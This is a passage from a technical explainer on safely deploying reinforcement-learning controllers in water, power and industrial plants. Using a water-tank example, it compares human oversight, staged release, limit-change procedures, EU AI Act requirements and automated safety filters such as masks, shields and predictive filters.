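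The experiment cannot show whether people would catch bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the controller's suggestions as optimal throughout. A student who copied every number without thinking would have done well. The three scenarios were also too short to show whether operators lose their skills after months of relying on a system. The group sizes in the paper, 23 and 25, add up to 48 instead of 47.

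An earlier experiment, which Abbas and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a system for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant emergency, and it cut both errors and decision time by 25%. The two studies support using advice to save time, but they give much less support for relying on the same people to notice when the advice is wrong.

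Abbas and colleagues propose monitoring the operators as well. A statistical model used records of the plant and of each student's clicks to predict with 95.8% accuracy whether the student would fail. In a future version, such a prediction could prompt the system to ask the operator for approval to take over. Asking first is risky when a tank is close to its limit, because it gives an overloaded operator one more question to answer. It would be safer to send the fallback action first and ask afterwards.

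Plants can also give operators practice. The planted faults used to test inspectors before deployment can test operators too, if a simulator shows the faults on the ordinary control screens. Operators should run the plant by hand at scheduled times, when they are ready, so that an emergency isn't their first time doing it in a year. These drills also provide the response times needed for the time budget.

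### Stages of release

Developers usually give a controller authority in stages. The table sets out three, with conditions for moving on that would suit the water tank.

| Stage | Who sends commands | What people do | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator | Accept or reject each recommendation | The controller has proposed no excluded action in a large number of decisions, including simulated runs from every critical state |
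| Supervised control | The controller, within narrow limits | Watch, and take over if necessary | Operators have taken over within the time budget in drills, and the mask rarely has to block anything |
| Bounded autonomy | The controller, within the full safe limits | Answer alarms, review logs and keep practising | Retraining or new equipment returns the controller to an earlier stage |

Google followed this sequence in cooling its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) dates the first recommendation system to 2016. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, and those cooling systems used around 40% less energy. Google then gave the system direct control at several data centres.

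*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes almost the same stages for water networks in Jordan. The program first sends alerts, then makes recommendations that need approval, and finally controls the network under human oversight. Critical functions still need an operator's approval, and the program does not act automatically when its confidence is low. The system is a proof of concept, and its agent follows written policies instead of learning by trial.

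The limits can start narrower than safety requires. In the blog post *AI controls support AI demand surge*, Phaidra, a company that sells cooling control, describes keeping temperature settings well inside the customer's contractual limits for the first few months. For the tank, the engineers could allow a band of 8 to 12 at first and widen it later. The mask has to be on from the first day of supervised control, because in the fastest cases the operator cannot respond in time.

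Time without an accident is a weak criterion for moving on. To show with 95% confidence that a controller makes fewer than one dangerous proposal in 10,000, engineers need to observe about 30,000 decisions with no dangerous proposals. That takes three weeks at one decision a minute, 104 days at one every five minutes and 312 days at the tank's pace. BCOOLER was in control on alternate days during a three-month trial at each site, so it made roughly 13,000 decisions per site. Even if none had been dangerous, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 4,300. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, and a trial in mild weather provides little information about how a controller would behave in a heatwave.

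The advice stage also limits what engineers can learn about the controller, because the plant reaches only the states that the operator's actions lead to. If the controller would have let the tank fall to 5 before a peak but the operator kept it higher, nobody finds out what the controller would have done at 5. The engineers have to test its behavior in such states in simulation or discover it during supervised control.

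Agreement with operators is another tempting criterion, and one company has built it into its release process. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe reinforcement-learning controllers that have run in working car-parts factories since 2023. The program trains several candidates in a learned simulator and scores each one:

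score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × stability − 0.5 × |average deviation|

Stability measures how comfortably the product stays within its specification. The deviation is the difference between the candidate controller's settings and those the operators used. The program installs a candidate only if it also outperforms the controller already in use.

When the company removed the deviation penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the controllers installed there, although all of them had met the accuracy and stability thresholds. Few override rates have been published, but this one is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues state that they evaluated 15 controllers, and no whole number of controllers out of 15 equals 23%. The figure comes from the company's own records, without an outside audit.

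The penalty may also reduce overrides without making a controller safer. If the tank's operators habitually let the level sit at 10 just before a peak, a controller that correctly starts filling early would be penalized. The printed formula also averages the deviations before taking the absolute value, so a controller that set a temperature 5 degrees too high half the time and 5 degrees too low the other half would receive no penalty. Engineers should examine every disagreement in a critical state individually, since either the controller or the operator may be right.

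### Changing a hand-set value

Masks, frozen values and operating limits need their own rules, because one wrong number can flood a tank even when the controller is good. BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Its developers wrote them with the facility managers and Trane, which provided the building management system. The managers had never had to state their rules so exactly, and some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. The developers then had to find which limits conflicted and work with Trane to fix them.

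The factories that Gu and colleagues describe keep separate settings for each site, and the company has found that its data-quality thresholds need periodic review as products change. These practices are useful, but a plant also needs to specify who can loosen a safety limit and who checks the change.

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the slow valve with one that closes in a single step. The last safe level for an open valve rises from 17 to 19, and with the sensor margins the mask could start at a reading of 17 instead of 15. A sound procedure for making that change would be:

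1. The process engineer proposes the new limit and records the reason, the measured closing time and every other value that depends on it.
2. A second engineer, who has not seen the proposed number, works out the limit independently from the valve test.
3. The program repeats the backward calculation from the overflow and confirms that every state still has a safe action.
4. The operations manager approves the change, and the program logs the old and new values, the names, the date and the version of the controller.
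5. The controller runs with the new limit in simulation and then under supervision before it returns to bounded autonomy.

The calculation in step 2 is independent because people who see a plausible number tend to confirm it. Recording the physical assumption in step 1 lets an engineer search the log for every entry that relied on the old valve after it is replaced. This matters most if the new valve is slower, because entries based on the faster one would then be dangerous.

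Operators on shift need a faster way to tighten a limit, for instance when they suspect a faulty level sensor. But a stricter limit can be unsafe. If an operator bans opening the valve at level 2 during a peak, the tank will run dry. The program should therefore check that a safe action remains before it accepts the restriction, and the restriction should expire at the end of the shift unless an engineer renews it.

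Some changes are decisions about priorities. For example, two fixed values rank an overflow as worse than an empty tank, and a programmer who reversed them would change which customers bear the risk. Whoever is accountable for both flooding and water supply should approve that ranking.

Retraining can also overwrite a preset value without anyone deciding to change it. A plant that retrains its controller every day, as BCOOLER's engineers did, would need a program that checks the values against the approved list after each retraining and blocks the new version from being installed if any differ. People would review the list itself after any equipment change, near miss or repeated override, and at least once a year.

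### What working plants report

Several organisations have described how people can take over from their controllers, but they are much more specific about who has the authority to do so than about how often it happens.

At Google's data centres, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and looks for the settings that use the least energy within its safety limits. Cooling Post reports that the local control system verifies each action before carrying it out. According to 9to5Google, the AI also discards low-confidence actions, and operators can switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

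It is uncertain whether the data-centre system counts as evidence about reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* excludes it until a public primary source shows that the controller uses reinforcement learning, since it might be a form of predictive control. The BCOOLER paper, written partly by Google and DeepMind staff, calls its reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. That single sentence supports the connection but does not describe the data-centre system in detail.

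BCOOLER's hand-over rules are clearer. The building's existing controller was in charge by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the existing system if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The developers and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

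This arrangement suits a plant where the existing controller is a safe fallback, and it makes restarting a deliberate human decision. The developers sometimes discovered faulty sensor data only after noticing that BCOOLER had lost control. The paper does not report how often this happened or how many of the switch-offs were manual, so another plant cannot estimate the operators' workload.

The main example in water treatment is RL Core (also written RLCore), a company founded by researchers including Martha White and Adam White. An earlier project by its founders, *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), used reinforcement-learning methods to predict readings at a working drinking-water plant, but did not control the plant. *From Research to Reality*, by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), reports that RL Core's control system is now active at three water and wastewater sites.

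Before a controller goes live, RL Core's engineers and the plant's operators agree on hard limits for variables such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds, according to Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025). The controller learns only within these limits. RL Core advertises that operators can give the controller more authority as they come to trust it and can override it at any time.

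In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the company's chief executive, White, gives a football match as an example of why operators need to be able to take over from the controller. The operator knows that demand will rise, but the controller does not. White adds that the controller does not learn directly from operators' takeovers, although it starts with a year or two of the plant's records, which reflect their past choices. Not learning from takeovers avoids the bias that interventions can cause, but the operator may have to step in again at the next match.

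RLCore claims that live deployments have improved chemical and energy consumption by 15–25%, but its *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports a 13% fall in chemical costs at one working plant. The controller there adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can remove them. The average response time fell from 12 hours to 1, a 92% reduction that the company describes as a 95% improvement. The chief executive also mentions a 15–20% saving for another customer, but that figure came from a simulation.

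If operators take over from the learning controller and adjust the dose by hand, the plant may again need half a day to respond to a change in the raw water. Either the hard limits have to be safe for that long, or the plant needs an automatic fallback that is simpler than the learning controller but faster than a person.

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union and Switzerland, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service. In the grid case, a software assistant recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines and learns from the operator's feedback. The railway case includes a system in which people and software work out new schedules together. It also includes a highly automated system whose supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such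 as the priority of certain trains.

For air traffic, the program would suggest when to split or merge sectors of airspace. The lower levels of automation need a supervisor's consent, while at the highest level the supervisor can only revise a decision after the program has carried it out. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question how far humans can feasibly oversee such systems.

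These are plans and research cases, with no record of overrides in daily service. The project trains its controllers in simulators, using Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024, *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*). Of the systems described here, only the car-parts factories have a published override rate.

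### What the law and official guidance require

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment. In this non-binding guidance, the agencies advise owners to train their staff in the risks of AI, test models continuously, maintain human oversight and include AI failures in their incident response plans.

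The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

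The duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it shortly beforehand, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

It may be unclear whether the Act covers a given controller. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that it can function without. A learned blocker that prevents overflows fits this description well. The owner of a controller that only reduces chemical costs would need legal advice, because such a controller fits the description less well even though its mistakes could cause harm.

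Article 14 also requires that stopping the system leaves it in a safe state. For the water tank, a stop button that only disconnects the controller could leave the valve open at level 17, and the tank would overflow four steps later. The button must therefore trigger the fallback action for the current state.

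## Choosing between human-set values and automated safe exploration

Some dangers develop too quickly for an operator to stop, so a program has to handle them. The simplest solution is an action mask, where people decide in advance which actions to block in each state and the program looks up their decisions. In automated safe exploration, the program itself determines how to avoid harm during learning or operation. People then don't have to list every critical state, but they still have to provide inputs such as a limit, a set of rules or a model of the plant beforehand.

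### Limiting the average harm

Constrained learning gives the controller a second score, called the cost, alongside the reward. For the tank, the cost could be 1 when the water overflows and 0 otherwise. The controller looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, γ is a discount factor that can differ from the one for rewards, and d is a limit that people choose. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple as long as the average cost exceeds the limit. This is in effect the reward penalty from earlier sections, except that the program adjusts the penalty's size automatically.

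Constrained learning doesn't need a model of the plant, but the controller has to cause some overflows to learn about them. The limit also applies only to the average. With one-day runs, no discounting and d set to 0.01, a controller that floods the street once every hundred days meets the limit.

In *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated 80-cubic-metre rooftop tanks. The controller decided every hour how much water to pump. They measured risk by how far the water was from the half-full mark and how much power the pumps drew. The constrained controller had to keep its expected risk no higher than that of a trusted controller. In tests covering 20 buildings for a year, it often exceeded this limit, though less often than a controller without the constraint.

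Yang and colleagues then added random noise to the water demand. When the limit was strict, the constrained controller broke it more often than the unconstrained one. The constrained controller had learned to meet the limit on average under the earlier demand pattern, without the noise.

### Checking each action against a safe set

Other methods check every action before it reaches the plant. They rely on a safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can still avoid the harm.

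A shield starts with formal rules, such as "the level never exceeds 20", and a model of everything the plant might do next. A program uses them to calculate the risk of each action in each state, usually as the lowest achievable probability of ever breaking a rule after that action. It then allows only actions that satisfy

risk(s, a) ≤ δ

If the threshold δ is zero and the model is complete, the controller can never break a rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with lava. The shielded controllers slipped into the lava only a few times, while a controller without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. On the tank, however, a risk of 0.001 in each of 96 daily decisions would add up to about a 9% chance of an overflow each day.

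A control barrier function, B, gives each state a number that is negative outside the safe set and zero or higher inside it. The program allows an action only if the predicted next state s′ satisfies

B(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) B(s)

where κ (kappa) is greater than 0 and at most 1. The safety margin can shrink by at most the share κ in one step, so it never becomes negative. This works only if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition.

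The obvious barrier function for the tank is 20 minus the level. This works with an instant valve, but with the slow valve the function must also subtract the water that will still enter, so it becomes 17 minus the level when the valve is open. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that constructing a valid barrier function takes considerable manual work.

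A predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for learning controllers, plans several steps ahead. If the controller proposes action û, the filter looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that does the following:

- minimises (û − u₀)², so that the first action is as close as possible to the proposal
- keeps every predicted state and action within the limits
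- ends in a terminal set, where a simple known controller can keep the plant safe from then on

The filter sends u₀ to the plant and repeats the calculation at the next step. It needs a model, the limits and the terminal set. If all three are correct and the filter finds a plan at the start, it will find one at every later step, because it can take the previous plan, drop its first action and add one action from the simple controller at the end.

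Cautious exploration begins in a region that people already know to be safe and extends it gradually. The program predicts the safety margin m(s) in a nearby state and estimates its own uncertainty σ(s). It enters the state only if

m(s) − kσ(s) ≥ 0

and if it can return from there. The constant k sets how cautious it is. On the tank, the program could close the slow valve at level 12, see the water stop at 15, and then try 13. By continuing in this way, it would reach the limit of 17 without an overflow. But if it ran all these tests during normal demand, it would not learn that the water rises further when customers use less. The method is safe with high probability if its uncertainty estimates are correct.

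*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shielding can in theory prevent every violation, but often relies on a model, a predefined safe set or an external supervisor. It also suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the controller learns to stay within the limits. This would be risky with a neural network, since the Pong controllers described earlier forgot the danger once they stopped encountering it.

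### A predictive filter on the water tank

If the slow valve is open at water level 17 in normal demand and the controller proposes to leave it open, a hand-made mask looks up this state and closes the valve. The water then stops at 20. This example leaves out the margins for sensor error.

A predictive filter's decision depends on how far it looks ahead, because leaving the valve open at level 17 causes an overflow only on the fourth step. The table shows what happens if the filter has no terminal set and closes the valve when it can't find a plan.

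| Steps the filter looks ahead | Decision at level 17 | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the valve open | 23 |
| 2 | Leave the valve open | 22 |
| 3 | Leave the valve open | 21 |
| 4 | Close the valve | 20 |

A terminal set would correct the shorter filters. If the engineers require every plan to end in a state from which closing the valve still prevents an overflow, even the one-step filter closes the valve at level 17. But that set is the list of safe levels they used for the mask, so the one-step filter adds little to the mask. A longer prediction lets them supply a simpler set, such as "valve shut, level no higher than 20".

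Predicting four steps ahead is still not enough to prevent the tank from running dry, because the cause can occur fourteen steps earlier. To prevent this, the engineers must either extend the prediction beyond the next peak or include the water needed for the peak in the terminal set.

The filter also needs the same sensor margins as the mask. If the sensor reads 15 when the true level is 17, and the filter treats the reading as exact, it predicts that the water will stop at 19, so it leaves the valve open and the tank overflows.

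### When the outflow model is wrong

In normal demand, the open valve lets in 2 units of water per step and customers draw 1. The next table compares the four-step filter with a mask that closes the valve at level 17 and above, when the real outflow differs from 1 unit per step. Neither uses sensor margins, and both start from below level 13.

| Situation | Highest level with the filter | Highest level with the mask |
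|---|---|---|
| Outflow is 1, as both assume | 20 | 20 |
| Outflow falls to 0, but both still assume 1 | 23 or 24 | 23 or 24 |
| Outflow falls to 0, and a flow meter informs the filter | 19 or 20 | 23 or 24 |
| Outflow is 1, but a faulty flow meter reports 2 | 24 | 20 |

A human-set value and an automated safety filter fail in the same way when they rely on the same wrong assumption. The water rises by 2 units per step, so the valve starts to close too late. With a flow meter, the filter can recalculate the safe level and close the valve when the water reaches 13 or 14, but only if demand falls before the water gets that high.

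A faulty meter has the opposite effect. According to the filter's model, inflow and outflow are equal and the level will stay constant, so the filter leaves the valve open even at level 20. By the time it fails to find a safe plan, the water has already spilled. The mask doesn't use the meter, so the fault doesn't affect it.

The engineers could design the mask for zero demand instead, but it would have to close the valve at level 13 and above. With the margins for sensor error and delay, it would close at a reading of 10. That is the tank's target level, so the controller could hardly store extra water before a peak.

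A filter with a poor model can do more harm than no filter. Yin and colleagues tested a predictive filter with a simplified physics model on a simulated cart that balances a pole. When the cart followed a moving target under noisy control, it broke its limits on 23% of steps without the filter and 68% with it. When the cart had to hold a fixed position with the same noise setting, the filter reduced violations from 79% of steps to none. With more noise, the filter could not find a plan. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short look-ahead, but the simplified model may also have contributed.

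The same type of filter did well on a simulated system of four connected tanks with level limits of 0 and 20. At the highest noise setting, the controller broke the limits on 49% of steps without a filter and on no steps with one.

Yin and colleagues also trained a filter by reinforcement learning without a model of the plant, and it broke no limits in their reported tests. Their mathematical test can certify such a filter as permanently safe, but it requires a linear model, so engineers without a model could train the filter but not certify it. The filter also learns from penalties for violating limits, so the training belongs in a simulator.

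### A runtime shield on a simulated power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a learned controller with a shield that simulates one step ahead. The upper layer of the controller chooses a general action, such as disconnecting a line. The shield predicts the loading of every line and rejects the action if any loading would exceed the limit. After a rejection, the shield sends a command to do nothing, according to the paper's appendix.

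In the main test, Malik disconnected a line in a small simulated grid and ran each controller 20 times for up to 200 steps. A loading above 1 is an overload.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single-layer with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-layer with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

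The shield tripled the survival time of the single-layer controller, but the lines still became overloaded. This result contradicts Malik's description of safety as something the shield enforces regardless of how good the controller is. The lines probably became overloaded because doing nothing is a poor fallback when the loss of one line has already overloaded others. The slow valve at level 17 poses the same problem.

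The shield also could not make up for bad choices in ordinary conditions. A program that chose actions at random behind a shield survived for 102 steps on average, while a learned controller without a shield survived for 164.

Malik then moved the controllers to a larger simulated grid without retraining them. All four versions survived all 200 steps, so this test couldn't show which was safer. Peak loading was 0.87 for the two-layer controller with the shield and 0.88 for the single-layer one without it.

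These results need independent confirmation. The paper gives the loading limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. It also describes two responses to a rejected action. In the main text, the shield searches for a similar safe action, but elsewhere it does nothing. The text also still contains an unfinished instruction to replace the figures.

### A policy supervisor on a laboratory water network

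Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, tested an automatic supervisor on a laboratory rig with real pumps, pipes and valves at Aalborg University in Denmark. The rig is a small-scale version of the network in the town of Bjerringbro, with an elevated tank that helps supply two areas. A reinforcement-learning controller set the flow from the main pumping station once a minute. It estimated action values using a formula with squared terms, and its policy was a linear rule.

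Before each action, the supervisor predicted the tank's level one step ahead and checked that

lower limit + Kσ ≤ predicted level ≤ upper limit − Kσ

Here σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and K sets the size of the margin. The supervisor also checked how much of the tank's water would be replaced each day, because stored water loses quality as it ages. If either check failed, the supervisor replaced the controller's proposed action with one that met the limits, stayed close to the proposal and kept the water fresh.

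In the first test, the supervisor used a simple model adjusted to fit the rig. The supervisor made most of the decisions for about five hours, until the controller had learned enough to take over.

For the second test, Ledesma deliberately gave the supervisor a bad model, with the tank at 0.4 times its real size and average demand at half its real value. If the pump supplied between half and all of the average demand, this model would predict a rising level while the tank was emptying. To correct such errors, the program learned from the difference between predicted and measured levels.

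At first, the predictions were very uncertain, and the supervisor intervened while the water level was still far from its limits. After three to four hours, the predictions had improved enough for the tank to operate safely near those limits. From about the sixth hour of the 15-hour test, the level stayed within its limits and the supervisor intervened only to keep the water fresh.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the rig had real delays, noise and imperfect pumps. It also shows that a supervisor can recover from a poor model by learning. However, Ledesma accepted some risk near the limits in return for better performance, and several details would need to change before a plant could use the design:

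- The supervisor looks only one step ahead. Ledesma assumes that the pump is powerful enough to correct any problem within that step, which is not true of the tank's slow valve.
- With K at 1, a level that just passes the check still has about a 16% chance of crossing the limit if the errors follow a normal distribution.
- If the uncertainty margin becomes wider than half the distance between the limits, the program sets K to zero. This keeps the calculation solvable, but it removes the margin when the model is least reliable.
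- The program adds random exploration to an action after checking it, so the pump receives a slightly different action from the one that passed. In a plant, the safety check should come last.

### Human and automated methods on the same task

*UniIntervene++*, the October 2026 study with a real robot arm, makes the most direct comparison between human and automated intervention. It tested one human-supervised method and three automated ones on the same five tasks. Its own automated method had a higher success rate than human supervision, but the two older automated methods did not.

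| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human corrections (HIL-SERL) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL, which recovers the robot arm from failure regions that people define beforehand, was less successful than human supervision on every task. These figures measure task success, not safety, and a person could stop the robot throughout, so they provide little evidence about an unsupervised plant.

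In the rooftop-tank study, Yang and colleagues compared constrained learning with a method that ties the learned controller to a trusted one. The trusted controller can be a set of rules that operators have used for years. A program calculates what it would have done with the same demand, and allows the learned controller to act only if

total risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's total risk so far

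The number λ (lambda) is the extra risk people are willing to accept. The program keeps part of this allowance in reserve, in case the learned controller has moved the water far from where the trusted one would have kept it. Without the reserve, the learned controller could stay within the limit now but reach a state where every action would exceed it.

This method never exceeded its limit in any test, even when demand changed. With λ at zero, it copied the trusted controller. As λ increased, energy costs and carbon emissions fell towards those of the learned controller alone. That controller had drained one tank to 10 cubic metres, a quarter of the target, because it was waiting for cheaper or cleaner electricity.

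However, the guarantee is relative to the trusted controller. If that controller would let the tank run low, the learned one may take slightly more risk. The study did not compare people with programs, because its trusted controllers were also algorithms.

### The trade-offs

| | Hand-made mask | Person watching live | Constrained learning | Shield, barrier function or filter | Cautious exploration |
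|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | Moderate at the start and after changes | High for as long as the person is needed | Low | High at the start if there is no model | Moderate at the start |
| Need for a model | Enough physics to calculate the limits | None, but needs experience | None | Needs a model with known errors | Learns one, but needs a safe starting region |
| Reaction speed | Immediate | Seconds to hours | Does not block individual actions | Almost immediate | Almost immediate |
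| Unforeseen states | No protection if the list omits them | May recognise the danger | Unpredictable | Protects only if the model and limits still apply | Avoids them until it has evidence |
| Lost performance | Fixed margins reduce capacity all the time | Delays and false alarms | Usually the least | Small with a good model | Slow learning |
| Ease of audit | Easy, since people can read the list | Difficult, since judgements vary | Difficult, since the limit is an average | Moderate, since people must check the model and code | Difficult, since the safe region changes |

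The ratings are for a plant like the water tank, with a few well-understood dangers. Where danger depends on many variables, as on a large power grid, a program that simulates each proposed action is more practical than a mask.

### How much to automate

Supporters of full automation argue that people are too slow and inconsistent to protect a plant, and the responses and takeovers described earlier support this. A filter can check every action and produces the same result each time.

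Supporters of human judgement can reply that these weaknesses mainly affect people who have to react quickly. Engineers who set a limit have days to think about it and can ask a colleague to check the calculation. The supporters' main argument is that the safe set is itself a human guess. Someone has to decide how full the tank may get, how low demand can fall and how much risk is acceptable. If any of these guesses is wrong, the filter will enforce the wrong limit even when it works as designed.

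People may also know things the sensors don't measure, such as the suspected contamination in the water-network study by Grammatopoulou and colleagues. A filter that checks only levels and flows would have kept sending the suspect water.

Supporters of automation can answer that the operators should enter this information as a new limit for the program to apply to every action. A written limit can also be tested in simulation, unlike an operator's intuition. This is a good reason to let programs enforce the limits, but people still have to notice when a limit is wrong. They could identify a limit that is too strict from a log of the filter's interventions, because the filter would step in often, but they couldn't identify one that is too loose this way, because the filter would hardly ever step in.

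For most plants, the best arrangement is for people to define the limits and a software filter to enforce them. Operators' own commands should usually pass through the same filter, since people make mistakes. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies this kind of check to racing drivers, using a filter that changes the driver's action as little as possible. In a plant, operators also need a way to bypass the filter when its model is clearly wrong, and each bypass should be recorded with who did it and why.

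### A decision procedure

Engineers can work through the following questions for each harm on their list.

1. **Is a single occurrence unacceptable?** If so, they should not rely on constrained learning, because it limits only the average. It suits harms that matter when they accumulate, such as wear on a valve.
2. **Can they describe the danger using sensor readings?** If not, they need a person watching or a blocker trained on human decisions. In both cases the program needs a safe fallback action while it waits for an answer.
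3. **Can a person respond in time?** If not, enforcement has to be automatic.
4. **Does the danger depend on only a few variables?** If so, a mask is usually enough and is the easiest option to check. If fixed margins would waste too much capacity, or there are too many combinations to list, they should consider a shield or predictive filter.
5. **How wrong could the model be?** The filter should allow for the largest likely error and look further ahead than the slowest remedy takes. Without a reliable model, engineers can tie the learned controller to a trusted one or explore cautiously from the plant's normal operating range.
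6. **What happens when the filter finds no safe plan?** The engineers must choose a fallback action for this case and test it, including with a faulty sensor and unusual demand.

For the tank, the engineers could keep the mask that closes the valve at a reading of 15 or higher. Because the mask doesn't use the flow meter, it still works if the meter fails. A predictive filter could close the valve earlier when demand is low, but it should never be able to override the mask. The engineers would also set the amount of water needed before each peak, and operators could raise it before a football match. Constrained learning could then limit how often the controller switches the valve on an average day, since one extra switch does no serious harm.
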